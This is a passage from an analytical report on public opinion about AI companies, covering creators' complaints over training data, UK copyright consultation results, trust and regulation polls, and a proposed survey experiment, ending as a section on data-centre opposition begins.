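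| Companies keep their training data secret | The need to trace one's work in order to claim a fee | Outsiders cannot find mistakes or get them put right | Correctability |
| A few companies took a risk for everyone | The harm that people fear | The people at risk had no say | Representation |

### What authors want

The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which collects fees for British writers when others copy their work, surveyed its members about AI, and 13,574 responded. Publishers Weekly reported that they were not necessarily against AI training on their work, provided they had given permission (91%), were paid fairly (96%) and were credited (87%). Most (77%) did not know whether a company had used their work. Among those who knew that one had, only 7% had given permission.

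The number of these authors who made permission a condition suggests that they want more than money. But they could ask for permission, payment and credit in the same questionnaire without choosing between them, so their answers don't show which they would give up first. A conjoint experiment, in which authors choose between deals with different terms, would be better evidence.

The writers surveyed were also more flexible about permission than you might think from the 91%. About 81% said they would welcome a collective license, under which one body makes a deal with AI companies for many writers at once, and 72% wanted to keep the right to opt out of it. Many would apparently let someone else give permission for them if they could withdraw it. ALCS licenses writers' work, so it has an interest in that answer, and the members who replied may care more about the subject than those who didn't.

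For some artists, payment would not resolve the main complaint. According to TechRadar's *The UK government gets it spectacularly wrong on AI*, campaigners in Britain argued that consent mattered as much as royalties, because an artist who opts out months after a company has trained on her work can't undo the damage.

### The British consultation on copyright

The UK government faced this complaint when it proposed to change copyright law. From 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025, it asked for views on four options: leaving the law alone, requiring AI companies to get a license in all cases, letting them train on copyrighted works freely, or letting them do so unless the owner had opted out. The government said at the start that it preferred the opt-out, combined with transparency rules.

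The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the results that December in its *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025). Of those who replied through the government's online survey service, 88% wanted licenses in all cases, 7% wanted no change, 3% wanted the opt-out, which was the government's option, and 0.5% wanted free training. TechRadar reported in its headline that just 3% of the public agreed with the government. It also incorrectly reported that the government's option had the least support of the four, when free training had less.

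These figures don't represent the public, because people choose whether to answer a consultation. A novelist who hears about it from her union has good reason to spend an evening on the form, while someone who uses a chatbot to plan vacations has almost none. Suppose that one adult in twenty earns money from creative work, and that these people are twenty times as likely to reply as everyone else. They would send about half the replies. Collecting more replies wouldn't help, because they would come from the same mixture of people. A pollster can therefore learn more about a country from 2,000 people chosen to resemble it than from 10,000 volunteers.

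DSIT said the preferences partly reflected the large response from creators and creative industries. Just under a third of all replies used template letters or answers that interested organizations had circulated. Most respondents from the technology sector, including AI developers, favored the opt-out or free training.

The consultation is still good evidence about people whose work the companies used. Officials took it seriously, promising that a person would read every reply and setting up a team of about 80 officials to do so without AI tools. But even as a record of creators' opinions, the 88% neither passes nor fails the sorting test, because a license gives a creator both a chance to refuse and a fee. Musicians who cared only about the fee would have ticked the same box as those who cared only about being able to refuse.

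In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 18 March 2026, the UK government said that the opt-out was no longer its preferred way forward. Creators had objected that it was impractical and would undermine the value of their work, while some respondents from AI companies and research thought it more restrictive than the rules in other countries. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that the government "no longer has a preferred option", according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*. The government promised to gather more evidence before changing the law, and decided not to intervene for now in the market for licenses.

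In a letter of 13 October, *AI and copyright* (2026), Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, asked which minister was responsible for AI and copyright after a reorganization of departments. She also asked when the government would launch the consultation on digital replicas of people's voices and faces that it had scheduled for the summer.

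Creators helped to stop a proposal they hated, but they did not get the licensing rule that most of them wanted. A creator could reasonably think that the government had listened, which would make the process look fairer, or that it had made up its mind before the consultation and was now hoping the argument would go away, which would make the process look less fair.

### What the wider public thinks about training data

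Two British polls of the general public gave results that favored their sponsors' interests. Cambridge University Press & Assessment, a publisher that wants AI companies to buy licenses, commissioned YouGov to survey 2,221 adults. In that poll, published by August 2025, 67% supported making companies pay for the content they had used and 9% said companies should not have to, according to InPublishing's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results*.

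The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, hired a different pollster, Freshwater Strategy (2026). CCIA's *British Voters Back AI-Friendly Copyright Reform to Allow Research and Training* (2026) reported that voters supported letting AI models learn from publicly available online content, such as blogs, news articles, forums and images. Supporters outnumbered opponents by 14 percentage points among all voters and by 37 among people who use AI. The announcement did not include the sample size or the exact question, which Freshwater Strategy published in a separate download.

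The results are compatible, because someone can think both that AI should be allowed to learn from websites and that AI companies should pay for the books they used. The wording probably helped each sponsor, because "learning" from a forum sounds like reading it, while "content creators" sound like people who have something to sell. CCIA also expects opinion to move toward its position as more people use AI. That may happen, but the gap between users and everyone else doesn't show that using AI changes minds, because people who already liked AI were probably quicker to start using it.

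The older American polls are worded with the opposite slant. In May 2024 YouGov asked 12,876 adults whether companies should be allowed to train on the open internet, "which includes large amounts of copyrighted data", and 44% said no while 20% said yes. A few months earlier, Pew Research Center had found that 54% of 10,133 American adults thought programs like ChatGPT needed to credit their sources, and 14% thought they didn't. Opinion may have changed a good deal since then, but the YouGov question is still a useful comparison with the CCIA one because its mention of copyright would have reminded people that the text belonged to somebody.

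Neither British question separated permission from payment. Some of the best evidence on that distinction comes from Australia, in Talbot Mills Research's *Consolidated findings* (2026), a July report for the Safe AI campaign that combines several surveys and rounds of focus groups. In an online survey of 2,010 adults, which the company's *AI attitudes report* (2026) dates to 20–28 January, 72% said they were very or moderately concerned about copyright issues from AI training.

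The survey asked about 17 concerns, and at least 66% of people were worried about each one. Misinformation and criminal misuse ranked highest, at 84%. Only energy and water use, conscious AI and growing inequality worried fewer people than copyright did. People asked about a list of dangers tend to be concerned about all of them, so the copyright figure reflects general unease more than strong feeling about training data.

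In May 2026 the company showed six online focus groups, 34 people in all, a hypothetical scheme, modeled on radio, in which AI companies would pay a capped fee that went to artists. All six groups saw it as a fair compromise. Participants thought the companies making the profit should pay, not taxpayers or users, and they were open to a workable deal rather than attached to the present copyright system. The scheme would presumably take away artists' power to refuse the use of their work, but this does not seem to have bothered participants much. Their complaint was mostly about the result, and a fair fee would have settled it.

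Thirty-four people are too few to represent Australia, and they were talking about other people's work. But the contrast with the British authors fits one of Thibaut and Walker's experiments, in which the accused cared about choosing their own attorney and observers did not. Creators may want companies to ask them, while the rest of the public mainly wants companies to pay creators. If so, the survey of British authors overstates how much the process matters to voters.

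Personal posts are different because almost anyone can be wronged by their use. Few people lose money when a company trains a model on their forum comments or family photos, so there is little to compensate, and the remaining complaint is that the company didn't ask. In 2025 Meta began training its models on the public posts of adults in the European Union unless they objected by filling in a form, so people who had never heard of the form were treated as willing.

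The June focus groups in Australia raised a deeper problem with consent, though they were discussing employers who use AI to monitor staff. Many participants said that a worker who agrees to monitoring to keep her job hasn't freely agreed. One said, "There's consent, and then there's, you know, consent." The same could be said, with less force, of someone who accepts a social network's terms because all her friends use it. Of the Australians surveyed in January, 87% called digital privacy important, a higher share than for any other issue on the list, including the future of employment. But the question didn't mention AI or training data, so it is weak evidence for this grievance.

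### Does training on public text wrong anybody?

Matthew Sinclair, who heads CCIA's London office, told a committee of the UK Parliament that he did not think learning was "ever what copyright was intended to police". He argued that AI models learn from publicly available information as everyone does, so training should not trigger payments. If he is right, companies did not need permission, and creators who complain that nobody asked them are wrong about what they were owed. Defenders of this view can add that people put text online for others to read, and that any single page contributes almost nothing to a model, a concern close to that of a participant in one of the Australian groups who wondered whether creators would end up with one cent each.

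The argument depends on whether training a model is enough like a person's reading. A person reads a few thousand books in a lifetime and can't produce millions of competing ones. The UK government's report also describes training as learning, but adds that models could not learn without human creativity and that their output may compete with the creators they learned from. People who find that competition decisive will say that permission to read a book doesn't include permission to build a rival to its author, while others will think that companies owe authors no more than other readers do.

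A mistaken grievance can still lower trust, so who is right doesn't matter much for the effect on public opinion. But this complaint could be less stable than others, because someone who comes to accept Sinclair's comparison with reading would drop the complaint without being paid.

Courts have not settled whether training AI on copyrighted work without permission is legal. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic and Meta, finding that training on books was fair use, an American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. The Anthropic ruling did not cover the pirated copies that the company had kept, and Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. The judge in the Meta case said that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances and that the authors' lawyers had made the wrong arguments. In Britain, the High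 Court in 2025 rejected Getty Images' claim that Stability AI, which makes an image generator, had infringed its copyright. Getty's appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

The Anthropic settlement is close to a real-world version of the sorting test because it offers authors money after the fact. An author who takes the $3,000 and is still angry that the company used a pirated copy has a complaint about the process.

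### Data workers

AI companies also depend on data workers, who label text and images or rate a model's answers to teach it which are acceptable. In January 2023, TIME reported that Sama, a contractor for OpenAI, had paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to label text that included descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. Decent pay and proper counseling would resolve most of this complaint, so it is mainly about the result. Former workers who petitioned Kenya's National Assembly that year also said nobody had adequately warned them about the material. If so, that was unfair whatever the wage, and it violated Leventhal's criterion of ethicality.

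It is unclear how widely the public shares this complaint. Talbot Mills Research asked Australians about 17 concerns, including students cheating and AI becoming conscious, but not about the conditions of data workers. Most people have probably never heard of the job, so the complaint probably has little effect on public trust. It could matter a good deal to the workers, though, and some of them know things about AI products that a safety institution would want to hear about.

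### Secrecy

Creators who don't know whether a company used their work can't ask for payment or challenge a mistake. Most respondents to the British consultation wanted AI companies to disclose the sources of their training material. In *Protect creators' rights*, a petition to Parliament that opened in April 2026, Edward Phelan asked for a legal duty to disclose copyrighted works in enough detail for creators to recognize their own. It drew 10,463 signatures, just over the 10,000 needed for a government reply but far short of the 100,000 needed for Parliament to consider a debate. The government replied on 27 August that it was reviewing how creators can control the use of their work, including what AI companies could reasonably disclose, and had not decided whether to require disclosure by law.

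Complaints about secrecy are only partly about process, because much of the demand for disclosure is practical. DSIT's officials noticed that people who supported licensing often supported transparency too, and the creative industries wanted disclosure to enforce their rights. If every creator automatically received a fair fee, some would probably stop asking for the list of works. Others would still object that if only the company knows what it took, only the company can judge whether it behaved properly. Technology companies said in the consultation that they also supported transparency, but wanted the industry to lead it and the commitments to be general. A photographer could learn from general commitments roughly what kinds of images a company uses, but not whether it used hers.

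Evidence about everyone else is thin. Imogen Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, describes a poll of 1,928 British adults run late that year by the Ada Lovelace Institute, the research body where she works. It found that 85% supported transparency about AI's effects on communities and the environment, and 82% supported transparency about costs such as energy use. People can want to know about these things without caring which books a model was trained on. A participant in an Australian focus group came closer to a process complaint, saying that not being told about the use of AI would bother them more than the use itself, but the group was discussing decisions by businesses and government.

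### "Nobody asked us"

The Collective Intelligence Project runs discussions about AI with people in many countries. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* starts from the observation that a small number of people make the decisions shaping AI, such as when to release a model and what principles should govern its behavior, and that these decisions will affect everyone. The complaint is stronger when the stakes are higher. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and their companies kept building more powerful systems.

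A client whose financial adviser secretly bets her savings may well fire him even if the bet makes her richer. Similarly, people who think AI companies risked their lives without consulting them could still complain if the technology turned out to be safe and everyone shared the benefits. Under Leventhal's criteria, their complaint would be about a failure of representation, and arguably of bias suppression too, because the companies that stood to gain also judged how large the risk was.

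Defenders of the companies can reply that inventors have never asked the public first. Nobody held a vote on the car or the internet, and voters who disliked them could elect governments to write rules. On this view, the public is already represented, and companies that obey the law have done their part. This reply is less convincing for more dangerous technologies, because governments can regulate cars after the first accidents but couldn't do much after a catastrophe that killed most people. Although the complaint is about the process, whether people find the process outrageous or normal depends on how likely they think such a catastrophe is.

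Davies extends the argument from companies to governments. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, written for the first United Nations dialogue on the subject in July 2026, he warns that both the use and governance of AI will lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash unless people have a meaningful part in shaping decisions.

Few pollsters have asked people directly whether they had a say. The closest question was in a November 2024 survey of more than 3,500 UK residents, published in *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Half of them did not feel that decisions about AI represented their views, according to Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation*. The survey is two years old, and "decisions about AI" could mean those of ministers, employers or companies. Many people also feel unrepresented in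 decisions about housing or taxes, so without the same question on other subjects, we can't tell how much of this feeling is about AI.

Parker's poll a year later is less direct. In it, 84% worried that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's. The people who thought AI most likely to harm them, such as older people and those without higher education, also felt least able to influence how the government regulates it. This overlap makes it harder to separate complaints about process from complaints about outcomes. These people may feel ignored because they expect a bad result, or expect one because nobody listens to them.

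Other surveys show that many people want AI development to slow down, which is different from wanting a say in it. Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass* interprets a December 2025 survey of 2,911 adults as showing that the British public did not ask for AI. In that survey, 65% said that AI was developing too fast, and the figure in Australia was 63%. A person can think so because she fears for her job, and she might be happy with a company that went slowly and consulted nobody.

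In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, polled American adults about "expert-level AI". Public Citizen, an advocacy group, reports that 57% rejected developing it under current conditions: 17% thought companies should never develop it, and 40% wanted a halt until someone proved that people could control it. The 40% would presumably drop their objection once they had that proof, even if nobody had consulted the public. The poll is therefore good evidence that many Americans fear the result but poor evidence that they resent the process.

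The British public seems to want a say in decisions about AI in public services. In a survey reported by TechRound, 52% wanted public involvement before public services adopt AI, and only 20% would leave the matter to technical specialists. That survey was about using AI, and nobody seems to have asked an equally direct question about building frontier models, such as whether companies should need public approval before they develop a system that might be dangerous, even if it turned out to be safe.

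## Do these complaints change trust in AI companies or support for regulation?

Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies and want tighter rules on the companies. Showing that this distrust causes the demand for rules is harder, and showing that complaints about data, secrecy or lack of consultation cause the distrust is harder still. The evidence suggests that people who distrust the companies want stricter limits on AI and are more likely to want governments to write the rules, but they seem about as likely as anyone else to want some regulation.

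### Opinion in late 2026

In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up from 60% ten months earlier, and 12% wanted less, according to *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Navigator Research, a progressive polling group. Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) wanted more, as did 57% of people who said they loved AI.

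Other pollsters got higher figures with different questions. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports that 76% of 2,980 Americans surveyed in October thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. The word "bipartisan" probably raised support by reassuring voters that the party they dislike wouldn't run the agency.

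The Associated Press and the research organization NORC polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% said too slowly, and a quarter said the pace was about right.

The highest figure for a specific rule comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, which found that 86% of adults supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Many respondents would have seen slower development as a benefit rather than a drawback. In the same poll, 47% thought American AI companies should slow down, and another 30% thought they should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

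Trust is low in all three polls, though each asked about a different group. Quinnipiac found that 45% of adults had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% answered "not so much", and 24% had some or a lot. In November, the Pew Research Center found that 33% had confidence in tech company leaders to act in the public's best interests, a lower share than for any other group Pew asked about, according to Ludwig (2026), in *Key finding*. Gallup (2026) asked about businesses that use AI, which include banks and supermarkets as well as AI labs, and found that 27% of respondents trusted them some or a lot to use it responsibly, down from 31% in 2025.

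Gallup's figure was lower still in 2023 and 2024. Trust rose a little and then slipped while lawsuits made complaints about training data much better known. If those complaints strongly affected trust, one might expect it to have fallen over the period. This is weak evidence against a strong effect, because few people would think of OpenAI's training data when a pollster mentions "businesses", and AI also became more useful in those years.

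British opinion is similar but milder than the American figures suggest. Most people in Britain have a negative opinion of AI firms, but tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*

A general question about trust is also an imprecise way to detect complaints about process, because trust covers both competence and honesty. In November, for example, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked Americans about the leaders of major AI companies. Someone might think that a company's engineers are brilliant but its promises are worthless. If she learned that the company had secretly copied a library of books, she would think it less honest but might even think it more competent.

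Agsten and Bruine de Bruin call distrust a key predictor of wanting regulation, and support this by reporting that 71% of Americans do not trust big tech companies at all to do what is best for society in developing data centers. That figure alone doesn't show that people who distrust the companies are more likely to want regulation than people who trust them. Even if the two attitudes were unrelated, 54% of Americans (71% of the 76% who want regulation) would hold both.

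The same problem affects the poll question that comes closest to a complaint about process. In April 2025, 73% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) that businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI, and 69% said the government was not doing enough to regulate it. The two majorities must overlap, but that doesn't show that people wanted regulation because of secrecy. The transparency question was also about how businesses use AI, and a company can be open about that while hiding what it trained its models on.

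### When most people already agree

If 86% of people already support a rule, complaints about AI companies can raise support by at most 14 percentage points. This ceiling effect makes a yes-or-no question a poor test of whether complaints affect support.

A complaint's effect on support for a rule is much harder to detect when most people already support it. Suppose researchers tell a random half of their respondents that a company trained its model on stolen books, and this persuades one in ten of those who did not already support the rule. If half the public supported the rule beforehand, support rises from 50% to 55%. If 86% did, it rises to 87.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard, the researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group in the first case and about 9,200 in the second. With a national poll of about 2,000 people, they would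 very probably miss the second change and might conclude that the complaint made no difference.

One in ten may also be too high. Americans who still oppose independent safety standards have heard years of bad news about AI, so one more story about a company's conduct is unlikely to change many of their minds.

A graded question leaves more room to measure a change in opinion, since someone who agrees somewhat with regulation can come to agree strongly. Questions that divide supporters of regulation, such as Quinnipiac's question about pace, also leave more room. A voter who learns that a company took data in secret may move from wanting AI companies to slow down to wanting them to stop, but a poll that asked only whether she supports regulation would record no change.

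Grievances could also make people care more about a policy they already favored. When Navigator Research asked Americans to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, 7% included AI in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October. Support for more regulation rose by only six points between December and October, so the larger change was in how many people considered AI a priority. Fear may explain this change better than grievance does. Quinnipiac conducted its poll after warnings about rogue AI agents, and when Navigator asked people to pick their two greatest concerns, 44% chose safety and security, more than chose any other concern.

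### A conjoint experiment in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) avoided the ceiling effect by asking people what kind of regulation they wanted. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country and quotas for age, gender and education.

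Each person compared nine pairs of proposed regulations, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Every proposal had a purpose (to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation), an author (government authorities or technology firms) and a level (national or international). A computer set these features at random. People chose the proposal they preferred from each pair and rated both on a seven-point scale.

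A proposal's purpose had by far the largest effect on people's choices. They chose proposals aimed at safety 12.5 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. They chose government-written proposals 2.9 points more often than firm-written ones, and international proposals 2.9 points more often than national ones. Even proposals with the less popular features received average ratings above the middle of the scale, so people seem to want regulation of almost any design.

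The averages combine countries with very different results. The table gives average agreement that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the effects of purpose and authorship in percentage points. A negative number in the last column means people preferred firms.

| Country | Agreement that AI requires regulation | Safety over innovation | Government over firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | 1.3 | 10.5 |
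| United Kingdom | 5.54 | 22.2 | 5.2 |
| United States | 5.40 | 16.8 | 2.8 |
| Germany | 5.30 | 21.0 | 5.7 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | 9.3 | −2.6 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | 14.2 | −3.0 |
| India | 4.77 | 3.0 | 1.6 |

In China and India, the preferences for safety are too small to distinguish from zero, as are the preferences in India and South Africa about who writes the rules. Respondents in China agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, but they cared least whether the rules favored safety and had the strongest preference for government control. People who say they want regulation may therefore want quite different things.

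Authorship is the feature closest to process, because it concerns who decides. It counted for less than a quarter as much as purpose. This fits the Swedish experiments by Esaiasson and colleagues, where getting the result they wanted mattered far more to people than how the authority reached it. The comparison is rough, because Lundgren and Tallberg told people nothing about how the authors would work, such as whether they would consult anyone or publish their evidence. Preferring one proposal to another is also different from accepting a rule that one dislikes.

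Lundgren and Tallberg found that the preference for government over firms as rule writers was 8.6 points stronger among people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs than among people with none of these. The first group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker. People who correctly answered three factual questions about AI also preferred government-written rules more strongly than people who didn't. Concern about who writes the rules may be found mostly among well-informed people, who are also the most likely to follow how a regulator behaves.

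Lundgren and Tallberg argue that rules which match public preferences are more likely to command trust and compliance, citing Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* among other works. This is an odd use of Tyler, who mainly argues that fair treatment matters more to compliance than getting what one wants. Lundgren and Tallberg may be right, but their argument is about outcome favorability, and their experiment did not measure compliance.

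### Who supports regulation?

Before presenting the choices, Lundgren and Tallberg asked how far people agreed that AI requires regulation, then looked for personal characteristics that predicted the answers. This analysis was exploratory, meaning they had not planned it in advance. They controlled for age, gender, education, income, occupation, country and several attitudes to estimate each characteristic's separate contribution.

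People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity scored 0.63 points higher on the seven-point scale of support for regulation than people who saw it as more of an opportunity. People who knew more about AI, and those who were older, richer or better educated, also scored higher. Lundgren and Tallberg report no significant link between support and political ideology, trust in government or trust in technology firms. If distrust of technology firms led people to want regulation, those who distrusted them should have scored clearly higher.

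Their supplementary regression table complicates this a little. In a model predicting people's exact position on the scale, those with high trust in technology firms score 0.13 points higher than those with low trust. In a second model, predicting whether they agree at all (a score of 5 or more), the odds of agreeing are about 30% higher among those with high trust. So if 70% of people who distrust the firms agree that AI requires regulation, about 75% of otherwise similar people who trust them would agree.

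Both figures are the opposite of what we would expect if distrust created demand for regulation. The table marks both as statistically significant, but judging by its standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of each estimate, only the second is significant at the usual 5% level. If there were no real difference, a gap at least as large as the first, 0.13 points, would arise by chance about one time in ten. The safest reading is that trust in technology firms has little connection with support for regulation in general, and that any connection is more likely to be positive than negative.

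People who trust technology firms may be slightly keener on regulation because the question did not specify who would do the regulating. Someone who trusts Microsoft could agree that AI requires regulation while picturing Microsoft and its competitors agreeing on sensible standards. When the experiment specified who wrote the rules, people who trusted technology firms still slightly preferred governments, but their preference was weaker than that of people who distrusted the firms.

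### An American study from 2023

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans who trusted AI companies were less likely to support limits on AI. The data come from a survey of 1,099 American adults between May and July 2023, matched to the census on age, gender, race, education, income and region.

The researchers measured trust in AI companies with three questions: whether people trusted the companies, whether they thought the creators of large language models put safety over profits, and whether they thought creators could control all current and future versions of their AI. The two outcomes were support for slowing AI development, through public campaigns or government regulation, and support for three bans, on AI smarter than humans, on data centers large enough to train it, and on sentient AI. The researchers did not ask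 about regulation in general.

The next table shows how strongly each attitude predicted support for slowing or banning AI, after adjusting for demographic differences and exposure to AI. Entries are in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around the average. An entry of −0.27 for trust means that when someone's trust is one standard deviation above average, their support for slowing or banning AI is 0.27 standard deviations lower than that of someone with average trust, or about 0.4 points lower on the seven-point scale.

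| Attitude | Slowing AI | Slowing AI, adjusted for perceived risk | Banning advanced AI | Banning advanced AI, adjusted for perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Perceived risk | | 0.49 | | 0.59 |

Distrust of AI companies was associated with support for both slowing AI and bans. After adjusting for perceived risk, the association with slowing AI was half as large, and the association with bans was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of both outcomes.

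Adjusting for fear may have removed a real effect of distrust from this result. A woman might read that a company ignored its own safety staff, stop trusting the company, and so come to fear its models and want the government to ban them. Her distrust led her to support a ban by making her afraid, so adjusting for fear would hide its effect. The adjustment would be correct for a man who has feared intelligent machines since childhood and distrusts anyone who builds them, if his distrust adds nothing to his support for a ban. A survey that questions each person once can't distinguish these cases. Bullock and colleagues favor an explanation closer to the first, suggesting that trust in companies may matter most through its effect on how risky people think AI is.

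Adjusting for other kinds of trust reversed Bullock and colleagues' result for trust in government. In the raw data, Americans who said they trusted governments supported slowing AI less than others did. After the adjustment, they supported it more. This happened because people who trust governments tend to trust AI companies too, and those who trust companies are less keen on limits.

They also cite evidence from environmental policy that distrust of business can make people favor harsher policies. Harring (2018) linked distrust of commercial actors to support for punitive environmental policies, and Dietz and colleagues (2007) linked low trust in industry to support for regulating fossil fuel use. This is roughly what one would expect from the ceiling, because where many people already accept that an industry needs rules, distrust has more room to affect how tough they think those rules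 should be.

### Why the studies disagree

The most likely reason is that the researchers asked about different policies. As the Chinese respondents show, people can like AI and want a lot more of it while agreeing that it requires regulation, but that attitude isn't compatible with supporting a ban on AI smarter than humans. Someone who trusts OpenAI has no particular reason to oppose safety standards, which OpenAI might meet easily, but has a good reason to oppose a ban that would stop its work.

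The measures of trust also differ. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about confidence in technology companies in general, which for many people means the makers of their phones. They asked this after the nine comparisons, in which respondents had repeatedly considered technology firms as possible regulators. Bullock and colleagues asked whether the makers of AI put safety over profits. This is close to Leventhal's criterion of bias suppression, because it concerns whether companies judge their own products without self-interest. Someone who answers no has already given a reason for wanting outside control, so a strong link with support for limits is unsurprising.

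The wording probably inflated some of the American results as well. Perceived risk had a correlation of 0.64 with support for bans among Bullock and colleagues' respondents, but only 0.11 with support for regulation among Lundgren and Tallberg's. Bullock and colleagues asked people whether they agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, for example, and whether they supported banning AI smarter than humans. These ideas are close to each other, and some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which raises the correlation further. Lundgren and Tallberg measured perceived risk on a scale from opportunity to risk, where that habit matters less.

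Country differences could also matter, because Lundgren and Tallberg's analysis estimates a single link between trust and support across all seven countries. If Americans who distrust technology firms want more regulation and Indians who distrust them want less, the combined estimate could be close to zero even though trust and support are linked in both countries. People in the seven countries clearly want different things, so a separate estimate for the United States would make a better comparison with Bullock and colleagues' study.

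The difference in dates probably matters least. Bullock and colleagues collected their data a few months after ChatGPT made AI widely known, and opinion could have changed a great deal by December 2025, but support for slowing AI development was already high in 2023. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 people from 18 to 21 July 2023, 72% preferred slowing it down and 8% preferred speeding it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). In the 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop. This stability doesn't prove that the link between distrust and support for limits has stayed the same, but it makes a complete reversal less likely.

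If this explanation is right, the studies are compatible, and people who distrust AI companies are more likely to want to slow AI down and more strongly prefer government over corporate rule-makers, but are about as likely as others to agree that AI needs regulation. However, both studies measured general distrust, and people can distrust AI companies for reasons unrelated to how they built their systems, such as dislike of billionaires or a bad experience with a chatbot. Neither study included questions about training data, secrecy or consultation.

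### How to test the effect of a grievance

Bullock and colleagues say their data could not test causation, and call for experiments. The most useful one would change only what people believe about how a company built its model. Researchers would first ask each respondent about a realistic dispute, such as whether a company should have to wait six months for an independent safety test before releasing a powerful model. Everyone would then read about the same fictional company, with the same model, benefits and test results, but the accounts would differ in how the company got its training data.

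Researchers can vary permission and payment independently, which gives four accounts of how the company got its data. If they only told half the respondents that the company had permission and half that it took the data, they couldn't tell whether people objected to the lack of permission or just to the lost income, because taking data usually means not paying for it. The numbers below are invented and show average trust in the company on a scale from 0 to 100.

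| | Company paid | Company did not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Company asked permission | 50 | 42 |
| Company did not ask | 44 | 30 |

Failing to ask lowers trust by 6 points when the company pays, which is the effect of the process complaint alone. Trust is 20 points lower for the worst account than for the best, but most of that gap would disappear if the company paid. A researcher who tested only those two accounts would attribute the 20 points to a mixture of complaints, and a campaigner could easily present the gap as proof that the public cares about consent.

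After reading the account, respondents would rate the company's honesty and competence separately and say how dangerous they thought its model was. Some will infer that a company that takes books without asking is also careless about safety, even though every account gives the same test results. If trust falls as fear rises, the grievance may be changing people's views by making them more afraid. Asking respondents about danger both before and after they read would show how much the account changed their fear, but it would also hint at what the researchers were looking for.

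The researchers would then measure support for regulation with questions that can show it rising or falling. They could offer a choice between voluntary standards, compulsory testing, a pause and a ban, and ask who should be in charge. Next they would tell each person that a regulator had decided the dispute about the six-month wait against that person's wishes, as Esaiasson and colleagues did with bans on religious symbols, and ask how willing the person was to accept the decision. Finally, they could measure cooperation, for instance by asking people to spend five unpaid minutes answering the regulator's questions. A complaint about a company might not change support for regulation but still make people less willing to help the regulator.

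Such an experiment need not be expensive. If the standard deviation of the trust scale is 25 points, 400 people for each account would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. The total, 1,600 people, is smaller than the 2,140 the Associated Press and NORC polled in September. To detect a 4-point effect on acceptance, about the average effect of a decision-making procedure in the Swedish experiments, researchers would need about 600 people for each account.

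Giving another group a story of the same length about harm, such as a model that helped criminals steal savings, would also help compare the grievance with an ordinary fear. Stories about harm can raise support for regulation. Bullock and colleagues cite Heinrich and Witko (2024), who found that presenting AI as a replacement for human workers increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. If a story about theft of data changed people's views much less than a story about theft of savings, process complaints would be real but politically minor.

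The main obstacle is that many respondents already know the complaints. Someone who has read about authors suing AI companies may assume that the fictional company behaved badly too, even if the account she reads says that it paid for everything. Her trust would be low whichever account she read, and the experiment would understate how much the complaint had already lowered trust. Researchers could reduce the problem by asking beforehand what people know about training data and checking whether the accounts have larger effects on those who know little. They should also question people again a few weeks later, since a reaction to a paragraph about an invented company can fade within days.

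## What does the opposition to data centers show?

Opposition to data centers shows that many Americans will act against the companies building AI, but it doesn't show that they act because the process was unfair. Companies are building many new data centers, which are warehouse-like buildings full of computers, to train and run AI models. They need local permission to build one, so people who object can act on their views by speaking at a hearing, signing a petition or voting. Most opponents seem to expect a data center to make life nearby worse and bring little in return. Secret negotiations and distrust of the AI industry probably add to the opposition, though no study has measured how much.

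### Restrictions and ballots

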